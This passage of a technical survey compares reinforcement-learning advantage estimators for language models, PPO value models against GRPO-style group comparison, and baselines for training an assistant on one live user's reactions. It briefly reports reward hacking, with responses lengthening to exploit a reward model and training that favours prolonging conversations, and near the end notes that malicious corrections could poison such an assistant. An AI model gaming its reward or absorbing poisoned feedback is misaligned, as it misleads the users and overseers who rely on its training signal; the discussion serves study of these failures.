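Here $\lambda$ sets the share of the preference loss and is unrelated to the $\lambda$ in GAE. They report less reward hacking with this mixture when training models for safety with learned rewards. They prove that the average reward improves, assuming that answers people prefer never score lower than answers they reject. A systematically wrong reward model breaks that assumption. The proof is also about the reward model's score, which can rise while the answers get worse.

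## Value models and group comparison tested against each other

Researchers disagree about whether a value model is worth training. In the RLHF experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, RLOO beat PPO by 10 to 32 points. On competition mathematics, VAPO used a value model to bring Qwen2.5-32B to 60% on AIME 2024, while DAPO brought the same model to 50% by comparing answers within groups. In both cases, the methods differ in much more than the advantage estimator, so neither result settles the question.

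Wei and colleagues ran a more controlled test, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. PPO and GRPO both used IcePop's policy objective, which dropped tokens whose probability ratio between trainer and sampler fell outside 0.5 to 5. The researchers varied the batch size (the number of complete responses or episodes per policy update), the task, and how much PPO relied on its value model.

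| | Simulated control | Mathematics | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Small network | Qwen2.5-3B base | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Longest episode | 5, 25 or 200 actions | One answer of 4,096 tokens | 64 turns, 65,536 tokens |
| Reward | Rescaled score at the end | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | Score from hidden tests |
| Batch sizes | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Policy updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
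| Training seeds | 5 | 3 | 1 |

In the terminal tasks, the model works on a computer by typing commands. PPO used VAPO's length-adaptive $\lambda$ with $\alpha$ at 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. In a long response, these settings give the final reward a weight of about 0.00005, 0.14 or 0.51, respectively, in the first token's advantage. The rest of that advantage comes from the value model's later predictions, which is called bootstrapping.

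### Alignment and noise

Wei and colleagues judge an estimator by the direction of its gradient, because the gradient's overall length has little effect on the updates made by optimisers such as AdamW. They compare the batch gradient $\hat g_B$ with the true gradient $g$ using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Two properties of the estimator determine this cosine. The alignment $c$ is the cosine between the estimator's average gradient $\mu$ and the true gradient. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of a single-response estimate divided by $\|\mu\|^2$. In a batch of $B$ responses, the part of the gradient that points along $g$ averages $c\,\|\mu\|$, while noise raises the average squared length to $\|\mu\|^2(1+\nu/B)$. Dividing the first by the square root of the second gives

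$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\hat g_B, g)\big] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

The approximation is good when the gradient's length varies little between batches. A larger batch shrinks $\nu/B$, but it can't raise the cosine above $c$.

A value model usually lowers the noise scale, but bootstrapping from its inaccurate estimates lowers the alignment. Group comparison without GRPO's division by the standard deviation has an alignment of exactly 1, because including an answer in its own baseline shrinks the average gradient without changing its direction.

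Take three invented estimators. Group comparison has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$, a heavily bootstrapped PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 200$, and a lightly bootstrapped PPO has $c = 0.95$ and $\nu = 400$. Their expected cosines are:

| Batch size | Group comparison | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 1,024 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
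| 4,096 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 65,536 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Setting two of these curves equal gives the batch size at which group comparison overtakes PPO:

$$B^* = \frac{c_{\text{PPO}}^2\,\nu_{\text{group}} - c_{\text{group}}^2\,\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{c_{\text{group}}^2 - c_{\text{PPO}}^2}$$

For heavy bootstrapping, this is (0.64 × 1,000 − 200) / (1 − 0.64), or about 1,220. For light bootstrapping, it is about 5,150, beyond which the gap is small enough that training runs could easily tie.

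Longer tasks should delay the crossover. An episode's gradient is a sum of one term per action, and terms from different steps are uncorrelated, so with a reward between 0 and 1 its variance grows at most in proportion to the number of actions. $B^*$ doubles if both noise scales double.

Wei and colleagues tested the formula only on control tasks, where about two million simulated episodes gave them a reliable estimate of the true gradient. The formula's median error was 0.003 for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, and 0.015 for Pendulum, a simpler balancing task. On HalfCheetah, group comparison's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 as episodes grew from 5 actions to 200. PPO always had the lower alignment there, but it had the lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 comparisons, so a value model doesn't guarantee less noise. The account is also less exact for language models, because AdamW rescales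 each parameter separately, which changes the direction of the step.

### The crossover in training

For the language models, the table shows average test scores in percent, measured as accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and as mean reward on two sets of terminal tasks. Before reinforcement learning, these scores were 20.0 and 18.0, respectively.

| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
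|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | Not run | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | Not run | 37.5 | 38.8 |
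| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | Not run | 39.1 | 38.5 |

On math tasks, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 points at 16. At batch sizes of 1,024 and 4,096, GRPO beat the heavily bootstrapped version of PPO and tied with the other two. On terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes, and all three methods tied at 2,048.

The control tasks show the effect of episode length more cleanly because only the length changes. On Pendulum, the batch size at which GRPO without the division overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO rose from 4 with 5 actions per episode to 256 with 25 actions and 65,536 with 200 actions. On the runner with 200 actions, both lightly bootstrapped versions of PPO still led at the largest batch size.

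Every run in a setting had the same number of updates, so runs with larger batches also trained on more data. In mathematics, 800 updates use 3,200 responses at a batch size of 4 and about 3.3 million at 4,096. The results therefore show that a value model helps when a run has few responses in total, but they don't show whether GRPO would catch up if it trained on small batches for longer.

PPO's lead is largest in the terminal tasks, but it is also least certain there. With one training seed, the reported errors reflect repeated tests of the same trained model, not differences between training runs. The value models were also given privileged information: the reference answer and solution in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state in terminal tasks. In mathematics, the policies' average test scores differed by at most 0.3 points when the value models lacked this information,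 even though those models explained much less of the variance in reward at the last token (0.53 against 0.97). Wei and colleagues report no such check for terminal tasks. They also used only one starting model for each language task and did not vary the size of the value model.

### What a larger batch costs

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied batch size on fixed hardware in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* The time to reach a target score is the number of responses needed divided by the number processed per hour. Larger batches increase the number processed per hour, because a GPU generating many responses at once reads the model's weights once per step for all of them. But larger batches may also increase the number of responses needed.

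Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 was trained with GRPO on mathematics, with the learning rate scaled in proportion to the square root of the batch size. Each row shows the training needed to reach 77% on two years of AIME problems, to the nearest tested checkpoint.

| Responses per update | Learning rate | Responses needed | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 123,000 | 9.5 |
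| 8,192 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 197,000 | 14.7 |
| 2,048 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ (not rescaled) | 205,000 | 16.9 |

Increasing the batch size up to 8,192 responses did not reduce learning per response, and it cut training time by as much as 29%. However, doubling the batch size without changing the learning rate raised the number of responses needed by 67%. With the batch size fixed at 1,024 or 2,048 responses, models learned at about the same rate with groups of 8 as with groups of 16.

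PPO showed a similar pattern with a different model on mathematics, science and logic. It learned about equally well per response with batches of 256 to 2,048 responses, but not with batches of 4,096. As batches grew, the policy's gradients became smaller, a sign of less noise, but the value model's gradients hardly changed. Larger batches may therefore help the policy more than the value model. PPO and GRPO can't be compared directly here because the models and tasks differed.

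The crossover in these results may depend partly on the policy's learning rate, which Wei and colleagues kept at $10^{-6}$ for every batch size. Taken literally, the square-root rule would make the rate 32 times as large at a batch size of 4,096 as at 4. If the rate was too high for the smallest batches, the noisier estimator probably suffered more, and tuning the rate for each batch size might let GRPO catch up earlier.

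A value model is still more compute-efficient when the compute budget is small. On terminal tasks, PPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a batch size of 128 scored 33.8 and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours. GRPO needed a batch size of 512 and 342 GPU-hours to score 32.9. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours of value pretraining, which all the terminal PPO runs shared. Adding all of it to this run's total gives 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute.

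All these GPU-hour figures are estimates for an efficient system. They exclude the CPUs that run the terminal environments. CPU use grows with batch size, so including it would add to the compute needed for large-batch GRPO. Generating responses accounted for about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours in terminal tasks, so a method that needs fewer responses can save enough compute to offset training a second network.

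### Rankings on preference data

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison with human preference data. It covers seventeen algorithms in more than 3,500 runs, using Gemma models with 2 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to answer Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. Both tasks used a learned reward model of the same size. The researchers also ran summarisation with a rule-based reward that combined word overlap with a length penalty.

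A 7-billion-parameter judge model compared each trained model's answers with answers from the model before reinforcement learning. The table gives win rates for some of the methods that used learned rewards. DPO (direct preference optimization) learns from pairs of better and worse answers without computing advantages. Actor-critic is a policy gradient method with a value model but no clipping.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
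|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE without a baseline | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| Actor-critic | 56% | 59% |

With 200 prompts per comparison, GRPO's 17-point lead over PPO on summaries is far larger than chance would explain. Its 9-point lead in dialogue is just under two standard errors. The judge was only 70% accurate, so if its mistakes were random, even a model that always wrote the better answer would win only about 70% of the time. GRPO's 75% win rate is therefore either luck or a sign that the judge favoured something in its style.

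For every algorithm, the search tried three values for each of three settings. For PPO, these were the learning rate, the KL penalty and the sampling temperature. The search did not include $\lambda$ or the batch size, the two settings that decided the outcome for Wei and colleagues. Most methods did best at the lowest learning rate tested, so lower rates might have changed the ranking. The ranking is good evidence about PPO as people often configure it, but weaker evidence about value models in general.

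A ranking at one model size may not hold at another. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared eight algorithms on GSM8K's school-level problems. Of the five methods run at both sizes, SimPO, a relative of DPO, was the worst at 1.5 billion parameters (38.7%) and the best at 7 billion (85.8%). Part of that reversal came from how well each model followed the required answer format. At the smaller size, the methods differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.5 on harder mathematics problems not in the training data. None of the eight methods used a value model, so the study can't show whether PPO or GRPO gains more from size.

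Group comparison does work on preference data at a much larger scale. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used RLOO to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, raising its score on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard from 62.4 to 87.0. The choice of RLOO was based on earlier results, and the paper did not compare it with PPO. The final score ranged from 69.8 to 87.0 depending on the reward model and the training prompts that came with it, a wider range than most gaps between algorithms in this section.

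### Why the earlier papers disagreed

Much of the disagreement arises because the papers tested different versions of PPO. Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO's reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ dropped below 1, but their value model had none of the later fixes, such as pretraining on real returns. VAPO had those fixes and trained on long solutions, where the noise scale should be higher and a value model more useful. Its batch size of 512 was also smaller than the size at which Wei and colleagues saw GRPO catch up on terminal tasks.

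The policy objective also differed, because RLOO normally runs without clipping. Comparing it with standard PPO therefore changes both the advantage estimator and the limit on each update. Qi and colleagues removed that difference by applying DPPO's limit to every method. They also gave each method the same number of responses per iteration, with Dr. GRPO sampling 16 responses per prompt and the methods with a value model sampling one.

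Under those conditions, the result depended on the design of the value model. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a conventional value model stopped improving on AIME 2025 after the first 100 steps. BPCO, which bounds the predictions and does not normalise the advantages, beat both the conventional model and Dr. GRPO. BPCO also won on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and roughly tied with Dr. GRPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. Testing only the conventional design on the first model would have led to the conclusion that value models don't work. The comparison used an equal number of responses and didn't count the compute for training the value model, so it measures learning per response, not per GPU-hour.

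Results also vary among group methods. In *VRPO*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and science questions whose answer labels came from a majority vote and were often wrong. Average accuracy over seven tests started at 22.4%, then fell to 14.4% with GRPO and 20.6% with PPO but rose to 23.7% with Dr. GRPO. Someone comparing only PPO with GRPO would credit the value model for the difference, but Dr. GRPO improved on GRPO by more without one, by removing the division by the group's standard deviation and the length averaging.

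### From checked answers to preferences

None of these studies varied both batch size and $\lambda$ with a reward model trained on human preferences, so we can apply the crossover to RLHF only by reasoning from its mechanism. The summaries in early RLHF work had about 53 tokens, while the mathematics answers here could reach 4,096. If noise grows with length, shorter responses favour group comparison, and a modest batch should be enough for it to match PPO on short chat answers. This fits the ranking by Spangher and colleagues.

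Batch size may matter less for preference rewards than for programming rewards. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) added improvements to PPO one at a time, starting from a batch size of 64. Increasing the batch size raised the share of introductory programming problems solved within five attempts from 38.1% to 42.3%, but the score on helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues stayed at 0.716. The programming model was also larger (34 billion parameters against 7 billion), so the type of reward is only one possible reason for the difference.

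Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, is riskier with continuous scores than the language-model results suggest. With right-or-wrong rewards and at most 16 answers, a group with mixed results has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. Reward-model scores have no such minimum. Rewards are also continuous in the Pendulum task with 25 actions, where the most varied groups eventually had standard deviations hundreds of times larger than the least varied, and GRPO did worse with the division than without it.

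The cosine formula also doesn't account for errors in the reward. When a reward model provides the scores, an estimator that follows the gradient more closely also follows the reward model's errors more closely, and a value model trained on the same scores learns to predict those errors as if they were real rewards.

Zhu and colleagues saw both estimators fail in this way when they trained a customer-service assistant on a learned reward for multi-turn dialogue. Responses grew longer because the reward model scored longer ones higher, and the average score fell from 85.9% before training to 40.1% with PPO and 36.2% with GRPO. Their method, VRPO, restricts how much information about the text the value model can use and ties its internal representation to a frozen language model. VRPO kept response lengths steady, and its score peaked at 88.1% and finished at 83.8%. PPO, with its ordinary value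 model, finished only four points above GRPO, and most of the protection against this failure came from making it harder for the value model to fit errors in the reward.

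## Learning from a live conversation with one user

In a live conversation, the user sees and reacts to only one answer per message. The policy could generate more answers in the background, but the user would never see them, so they would have no reactions to use as rewards. RLOO therefore has no other rewards from which to compute its baseline. GRPO fails too, because the mean reward of a group of one is the answer's own reward, so the advantage is always zero.

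A reward model could score the answers the user didn't see, but it would use general preferences rather than this user's. Asking the user the same thing again doesn't work either, because the conversation has moved on. A trainer can return to the same point and try another answer only with a simulated user.

### From a reaction to an advantage

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can carry out tasks on its user's computer. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains the language model behind it during normal use. Serving, judging and training run in parallel, so the assistant keeps answering while the trainer updates the model, but some answers come from an older version of the model than the one being trained.

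The system scores each answer when the next message arrives. A judge model receives the answer and that message, and outputs +1 for good, −1 for bad or 0 for unclear. Under its instructions, thanking the assistant or moving on to the next task counts as good, and asking it to redo, correct or rephrase something counts as bad. If the next message is the output of a tool the assistant called, success counts as good and an error as bad. The system queries the judge several times and takes the majority vote as the score $r$.

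That vote then becomes the advantage of every token in the answer:

$$A_t = r, \qquad r \in \{-1, 0, +1\}$$

The trainer doesn't subtract a baseline or normalise the advantage, because, as the paper explains, a real-time conversation offers no group to standardise over. It puts the advantage into PPO's clipped objective, with clip-higher widths of 0.2 and 0.28, and adds a KL penalty with a weight of 0.02. The project's web page, also called *OpenClaw-RL*, gives the same rule for the advantage.

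The GRPO label on this term is misleading, because training the personal assistant involves no group comparison and the method is REINFORCE with PPO's clip. The project's README file, *openclaw rl*, gives the equation $A_t = r$ under the heading "Advantage Estimation (GRPO)" and notes that reward normalisation is switched off. A later version of the paper writes the term as $A^{\text{grpo}}$ and states that, with one response per prompt, it sets the GRPO advantage equal to the reward. The label makes more sense for the project's other agents, which work in terminals and code repositories and sample eight attempts per task.

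The experiments with simulated users also depart from the stated settings. In the first version of the paper, they use a KL weight of 0, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ (ten times that of the project's other agents) and a training step after every 16 samples. If each batch gives one update, clipping affects only tokens whose probabilities already differ between the trainer and the serving copy. In that case, the policy stays near its starting point mainly because there are few updates.

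### What the user's words add

A vote discards most of what a user writes. "You should have checked the file before editing it" becomes −1 for every token, including those in the parts of the answer that were fine. OpenClaw-RL recovers some of this information through hints. If the message contains a usable correction, the judge condenses it into one to three sentences, and the system appends them to the original prompt. The model then computes how probable it would have found its own answer if it had known the hint. For token $y_t$ in context $s_t$, the advantage is

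$$A_t^{\text{hint}} = \log\pi(y_t\mid s_t,\text{hint}) - \log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)$$

Suppose the hint lowers the probability of one token from 0.2 to 0.05 and raises that of another from 0.1 to 0.3. Their advantages are −1.39 and +1.10. The hybrid objective adds the vote with equal weight, so a vote of −1 changes the advantages to −2.39 and +0.10. Training then pushes strongly against the first token and slightly toward the second, whereas the vote alone would have pushed equally against both.

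This form of distillation compares the same answer under two prompts, so it does not need a second answer. However, it cannot use every turn. A user who simply repeats the question suggests that the answer was unsatisfactory but gives no hint about how to improve it, so distillation alone skips that turn.

Bad hints can also produce large updates. In the later version, the judge writes three candidate hints, and the system picks the one that least changes the set of tokens the model ranks as most likely. The system also compares log probabilities for the four most likely tokens at each position, instead of only the sampled token, and limits each difference to between −1 and 1. In one run without such a limit, answers grew until half of them reached the maximum length, compared with a fifth when the limit was applied.

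### Results with simulated users

Wang and colleagues tested the first version on a language model playing a student who wanted help with school-level word problems from GSM8K but didn't want the answers to look AI-written. The assistant ran on Qwen3-4B. The model playing the student also rated how well the assistant's first answer to each problem suited the student, and the table shows the average rating over 36 problems. The untrained assistant scored 0.17.

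| Objective | After 8 updates | After 16 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Vote only | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Hints only | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The later version uses three simulated users and counts the conversation sessions the assistant needs to adapt to them, so fewer is better. The student now wants explanations that are easy to follow, a teaching assistant wants detailed grading comments, and a teacher wants friendly ones. Either each user trains the assistant separately, or all three train one shared model at the same time.

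| Objective | Separately | Jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Vote only | 21.1 | 14.1 |
| Hints only | 29.4 | 29.7 |
| Both | 15.0 | 10.3 |

Combining votes and hints worked best in both experiments. Hints alone beat votes alone in the first, where votes barely worked, but votes clearly beat hints in the second. The users, the measure and the distillation method all changed between the experiments, so these results don't show which signal works better alone.

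The column for separate training is the relevant one for a single user. Joint training probably needs fewer sessions because three users fill a batch of 16 faster than one, so each user talks to a more recently updated model. Their wishes also overlap, since detailed comments and clear explanations both require longer answers. Users with conflicting tastes might slow each other down.

All these users give unusually good feedback. They are instructed to ask for a rewrite whenever an answer falls short of one fixed preference and to approve it otherwise, so nearly every turn gets honest feedback on that preference. Real users have several preferences at once, change them, and often don't say what was wrong.

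### The cost of having no baseline

None of the three objectives subtracts a baseline from the vote. The expected gradient is still correct, but the estimate is noisier than it needs to be.

Suppose 70% of a user's reactions earn +1, 20% earn −1 and 10% earn 0, so the mean vote is 0.5. The table shows the weight each answer gets with and without subtracting this mean.

| Vote | Share | Weight, raw | Weight, mean subtracted |
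|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 70% | +1 | +0.5 |
| 0 | 10% | 0 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 20% | −1 | −1.5 |
| Mean squared weight | | 0.90 | 0.65 |

The variance of the gradient estimate is roughly proportional to the mean squared weight if answers with different votes have gradients of similar size and the true gradient is small relative to the noise. Under these conditions, subtracting the mean makes 72 reactions about as informative as 100 would be otherwise. This one-line change is useful when a user takes days to give another hundred reactions.

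Subtracting the mean vote reduces the mean squared weight more as the assistant improves. If 95% of votes are +1 and 5% are −1, the mean is 0.9, and subtracting it cuts the mean squared weight from 1.00 to 0.19. Without a baseline, almost every update reinforces whatever the assistant wrote, and a rare complaint counts no more than a routine approval. If an older copy of the policy wrote some of the answers, a non-zero average advantage also pulls the policy back towards that copy.

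If the judge awarded 2, 1 and 0 instead of coding the votes as +1 and −1, the information would be identical, but the mean squared weight without a baseline would rise to 2.90.

Subtracting the mean makes a neutral vote, which previously had no effect, count against the answer. That is right if 0 means a mediocre answer, but in OpenClaw-RL's instructions to the judge, 0 means that the judge couldn't tell. It would therefore be better to leave neutral turns out and compute the mean from the rest. In the example, the mean becomes 0.56 and the mean squared weight, counting the omitted turns as zero, falls slightly further, to 0.62.

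### Averaging over a batch of different prompts

Several methods for training on one response per prompt offer better baselines than zero, but they were built for large training sets and often have requirements that a single user can't meet.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, take the baseline from the whole batch. They subtract the KL penalty from each reward and then whiten the results. With a reward model trained on about 700,000 human preference pairs, they trained a Llama-3-8B model on 20,000 prompts and measured its chat quality on Arena-Hard:

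| Method | Responses per prompt | Score | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| ReMax | 1, plus a greedy one | 45.1 | 805 |
| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |

Of the results for these methods, this one is the most relevant to chat because the rewards came from learned preferences, not from an answer checker. It suggests that groups are not essential when a batch contains many different prompts. KL divergence also rose more slowly than under GRPO, which Hu and colleagues interpret as a sign of less reward hacking.

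They recommend the one-response version for real-time online sampling, among other uses, but their argument for its stability relies on batches of 1,024 or more, in which the mean and standard deviation hardly vary. A user who reacts to 30 answers a day would need about 34 days to fill a batch of that size.

With a batch of 16, the mean is still usable, but dividing by the standard deviation causes problems. In the example with 70% approval, the mean of 16 independent votes is typically off by about 0.2, which adds only about 0.04 to the mean squared weight. But with a user who approves 95% of answers, 44% of batches contain only approvals and provide no learning signal. Another 37% contain exactly one complaint, and dividing by the standard deviation gives that complaint a weight of −3.87 and each approval a weight of +0.26, so if the judge misread that one message, the error dominates the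 update.

Votes from one user are not independent. A bad answer may annoy the user for the next five turns, which lowers the batch mean used as the baseline, so the answer is penalized too little. The gradient is biased because the baseline depends on the answer whose vote it is subtracted from. Averaging only votes that arrived before the answer avoids this bias.

### Remembering past rewards

A running average does just that. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, keep one for every prompt. For rewards of 0 or 1, the tracker stores a count of successes and a count of failures, and the success share is the baseline. Before adding a new result, it shrinks both counts by a factor that depends on how much the policy has changed since it last answered the prompt:

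$$\rho = 2^{-D/D_{\text{half}}}$$

$D$ is the KL divergence between the two policies, and $D_{\text{half}}$ is the divergence at which old results lose half their weight. Suppose the counts are 6 successes and 2 failures, so the baseline is 0.75. If the policy fails on the next attempt, that response gets an advantage of −0.75. With $\rho = 0.875$, the counts then become 5.25 and 2.75, and the baseline for the following attempt is 0.66. The trainer computes the advantage before updating the counts, which keeps the baseline independent of the response.

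The method beat GRPO by an average of 3.4 points over five tests with Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a Python tool and checked answers. It also avoids waiting for the slowest response in a group, which made it up to 4.35 times as fast in a simulation of agent tasks with very uneven durations.

But the tracker needs several initial responses to each prompt, and it needs prompts that recur. A user's messages almost never repeat word for word, and each follows a different conversation. One could instead keep a single running average for the user, or one for each kind of task, such as grading or coding. Xu and Ding note that the same moving average works for rewards other than 0 and 1. OpenClaw-RL uses no baseline, which they note is valid but may have high variance.

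A single average adapts slowly when preferences change. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, and a change of taste drops the success rate from 90% to 10%. If the baseline averages the last 128 rewards, it is still 0.7 after 32 answers under the new preferences. The mean squared weight is then 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the correct baseline of 0.1 and 0.10 for no baseline. A long averaging window is therefore worse than no baseline just after the user's preferences change, when fast learning matters most.

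### Borrowing rewards from other prompts

Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, combine old information about each prompt with new information from the rest of the batch. Before training, the reference model answers every prompt several times, and a checker scores the answers. These scores give an initial estimate $\hat V_i$ of the policy's success rate on prompt $i$. For rewards of 0 or 1, the baseline works out as

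$$b_i = \hat V_i\;\frac{\sum_{j\neq i} r_j/(1-\hat V_j)}{\sum_{j\neq i} \hat V_j/(1-\hat V_j)}$$

The fraction is the other prompts' actual rewards divided by their predicted rewards. If the actual rewards were 10% higher than predicted, an estimate of 0.40 rises to 0.44. A further step adjusts the initial estimates for the policy's progress since the start of training.

At one checkpoint of a mathematics run, this reduced the squared error of the baseline by 69% compared with REINFORCE++'s batch mean, and with one response per prompt it gave a smaller error than GRPO's mean of eight responses. The gain comes from accounting for each prompt's difficulty, since a batch mean of 0.5 is a poor baseline for a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time.

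Gong and colleagues' method can't start in a live conversation, because nobody knows the user's messages in advance and there would be no user reactions for scoring the reference model's answers to them. A trainer could still use part of the idea by starting with rough predictions of how the user will react to each kind of request, then scaling them all up or down according to the latest votes.

### Predicting the reaction with a value model

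A value model can make such predictions for messages it has never seen, because it generalises from similar ones.

The simplest design predicts the outcome before the answer begins. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, train a value model to estimate the probability of success from the prompt alone, and give every token the same advantage:

$$A = R - V(x)$$

If the value model $V$ predicts 0.8, a correct answer gets an advantage of +0.2 and a wrong one gets −0.8. $V$ is only a baseline here, so an untrained value model adds noise but no bias, unlike in PPO with $\lambda$ below 1, where it can add both.

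With checked mathematics answers, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with SPPO averaged 58.1% over five tests, compared with 57.4% for GRPO with eight responses per prompt and 56.4% for PPO. SPPO did at least as well, at 58.6%, with a value model of only 1.5 billion parameters. Predicting whether a problem is solvable seems to be much easier than solving it. The equivalent in a conversation would be a small model that predicts the user's next vote from the dialogue so far. However, SPPO's batches contained 256 or 512 responses, and one user would take a long time to vote on enough responses to train even a small network from scratch.

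*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a value model that makes a prediction at every token. The method, SAO, trains on each response as soon as it is complete. It updates the value model twice for every policy update so that the predictions keep up with the policy, and it freezes the value model's attention layers because their gradients had been unstable. The copy of the policy that generates responses may change in the middle of a response, so SAO divides each token's probability under the current policy by the probability recorded at sampling, and drops the token if this ratio is outside fixed bounds.

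The value model made Qwen3-30B-A3B much more accurate on mathematics with a Python tool and checked answers. GRPO used the same rule for dropping tokens.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4% | 53.3% |
| One response, mean of the prompt's last 8 rewards | 79.8% | 55.3% |
| GRPO, eight responses | 93.5% | 70.8% |
| SAO, one response | 97.3% | 74.8% |

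Training with the per-prompt average barely improved on the starting model. This is hard to reconcile with Xu and Ding's gains, although their tracker discounts old results at a variable rate, starts from several samples and normalises over the batch.

Hou and colleagues also simulated a user whose favourite writing style changed from cute to *chuunibyou* (the grandiose manner of a teenager who imagines having secret powers) and then to classical. The policy had to choose one of these three styles, and a judge model gave a reward of 1 only if the text was good and in the current favourite style. SAO recovered quickly after each change. A baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards recovered more slowly and settled at a lower reward, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

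The experiment shows that a value model can follow a changing preference, but choosing among three named styles is far easier than discovering an unstated wish. SAO also depends on extensive pretraining of the value model, and one user's history is much too short for that. A developer could pretrain it on conversations with many users and then adapt it to one. Hou and colleagues caution that their results may not transfer to RLHF outside agent tasks or to shorter responses.

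The table summarises what each baseline requires.

| Method | Source of the baseline | Obstacle with one live user |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw-RL | None | Noisy updates |
| REINFORCE++ | Mean of the batch | Needs large batches |
| Single-stream Policy Optimization | Past rewards for the same prompt | Messages don't recur |
| BASIS | Stored scores and the rest of the batch | Needs scored answers in advance |
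| SPPO | Value model, prompt only | Needs data from other users |
| SAO | Value model, every token | Needs still more pretraining |

For a first system, it seems sensible to subtract an average of the user's own recent votes from each vote, but not to divide by it. Averaging over 20 or 30 votes would remove most of the avoidable noise and still follow a change of taste. The experiments described here don't test this approach on a personal assistant, so the argument for it rests on the variance calculation.

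### Wrong votes and missing reactions

A baseline reduces the noise from good and bad luck, but not the errors in the votes. If the judge reverses the sign of a fifth of its votes at random, the average signal shrinks to 60%, and the trainer needs about 2.8 times as many reactions to reach the same precision. Taking the majority of three votes would reduce the error rate from 20% to about 10% if the mistakes were independent. They probably aren't, because the judge reads the same ambiguous message all three times.

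Systematic errors are harder to remove than random ones. OpenClaw-RL's judge must treat every request for a change as a complaint, so if a user likes a draft and writes "now make it shorter", the draft is scored negatively. People who refine drafts over several turns would give mostly negative feedback, and the policy might learn to avoid drafts instead of writing better ones. Subtracting the user's average score helps with a user who is critical of everything, but not with a judge that misreads one kind of task.

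scitix's *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a copy of the project's code repository, advises users to give frequent feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This would remove much of the guesswork, at the cost of asking users to do extra work.

The last answer in a conversation gets no vote because no message follows it. The README's rule is to leave such turns out of training unless they are the only turn in the session. But the missing votes aren't random, since users often leave because their problem is solved. Suppose one kind of answer solves the problem completely and the user says thanks 40% of the time, while another solves it in stages and the user replies 95% of the time, always happily. With raw votes, the expected reward is 0.40 for the complete answer and 0.95 for the staged one, so training favours answers that prolong the conversation. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from each vote reduces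 these figures to 0.20 and 0.475 but keeps the preference. A trainer could instead ask for a rating at the end, or treat a task that the user never reopens as a weak success.

Some feedback is deliberately wrong. In the later version of the OpenClaw-RL paper, Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections or malicious instructions could poison a model that trains on them directly, and they call for stronger filtering of the training data. Hints are riskier than votes because a hint brings the user's text into the training signal, whereas a vote can only make the assistant's own answers more or less likely. Wang and colleagues also point out that a personalised model may encode private information about its user, which makes the trained weights a target for theft.

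## Conversations of many turns

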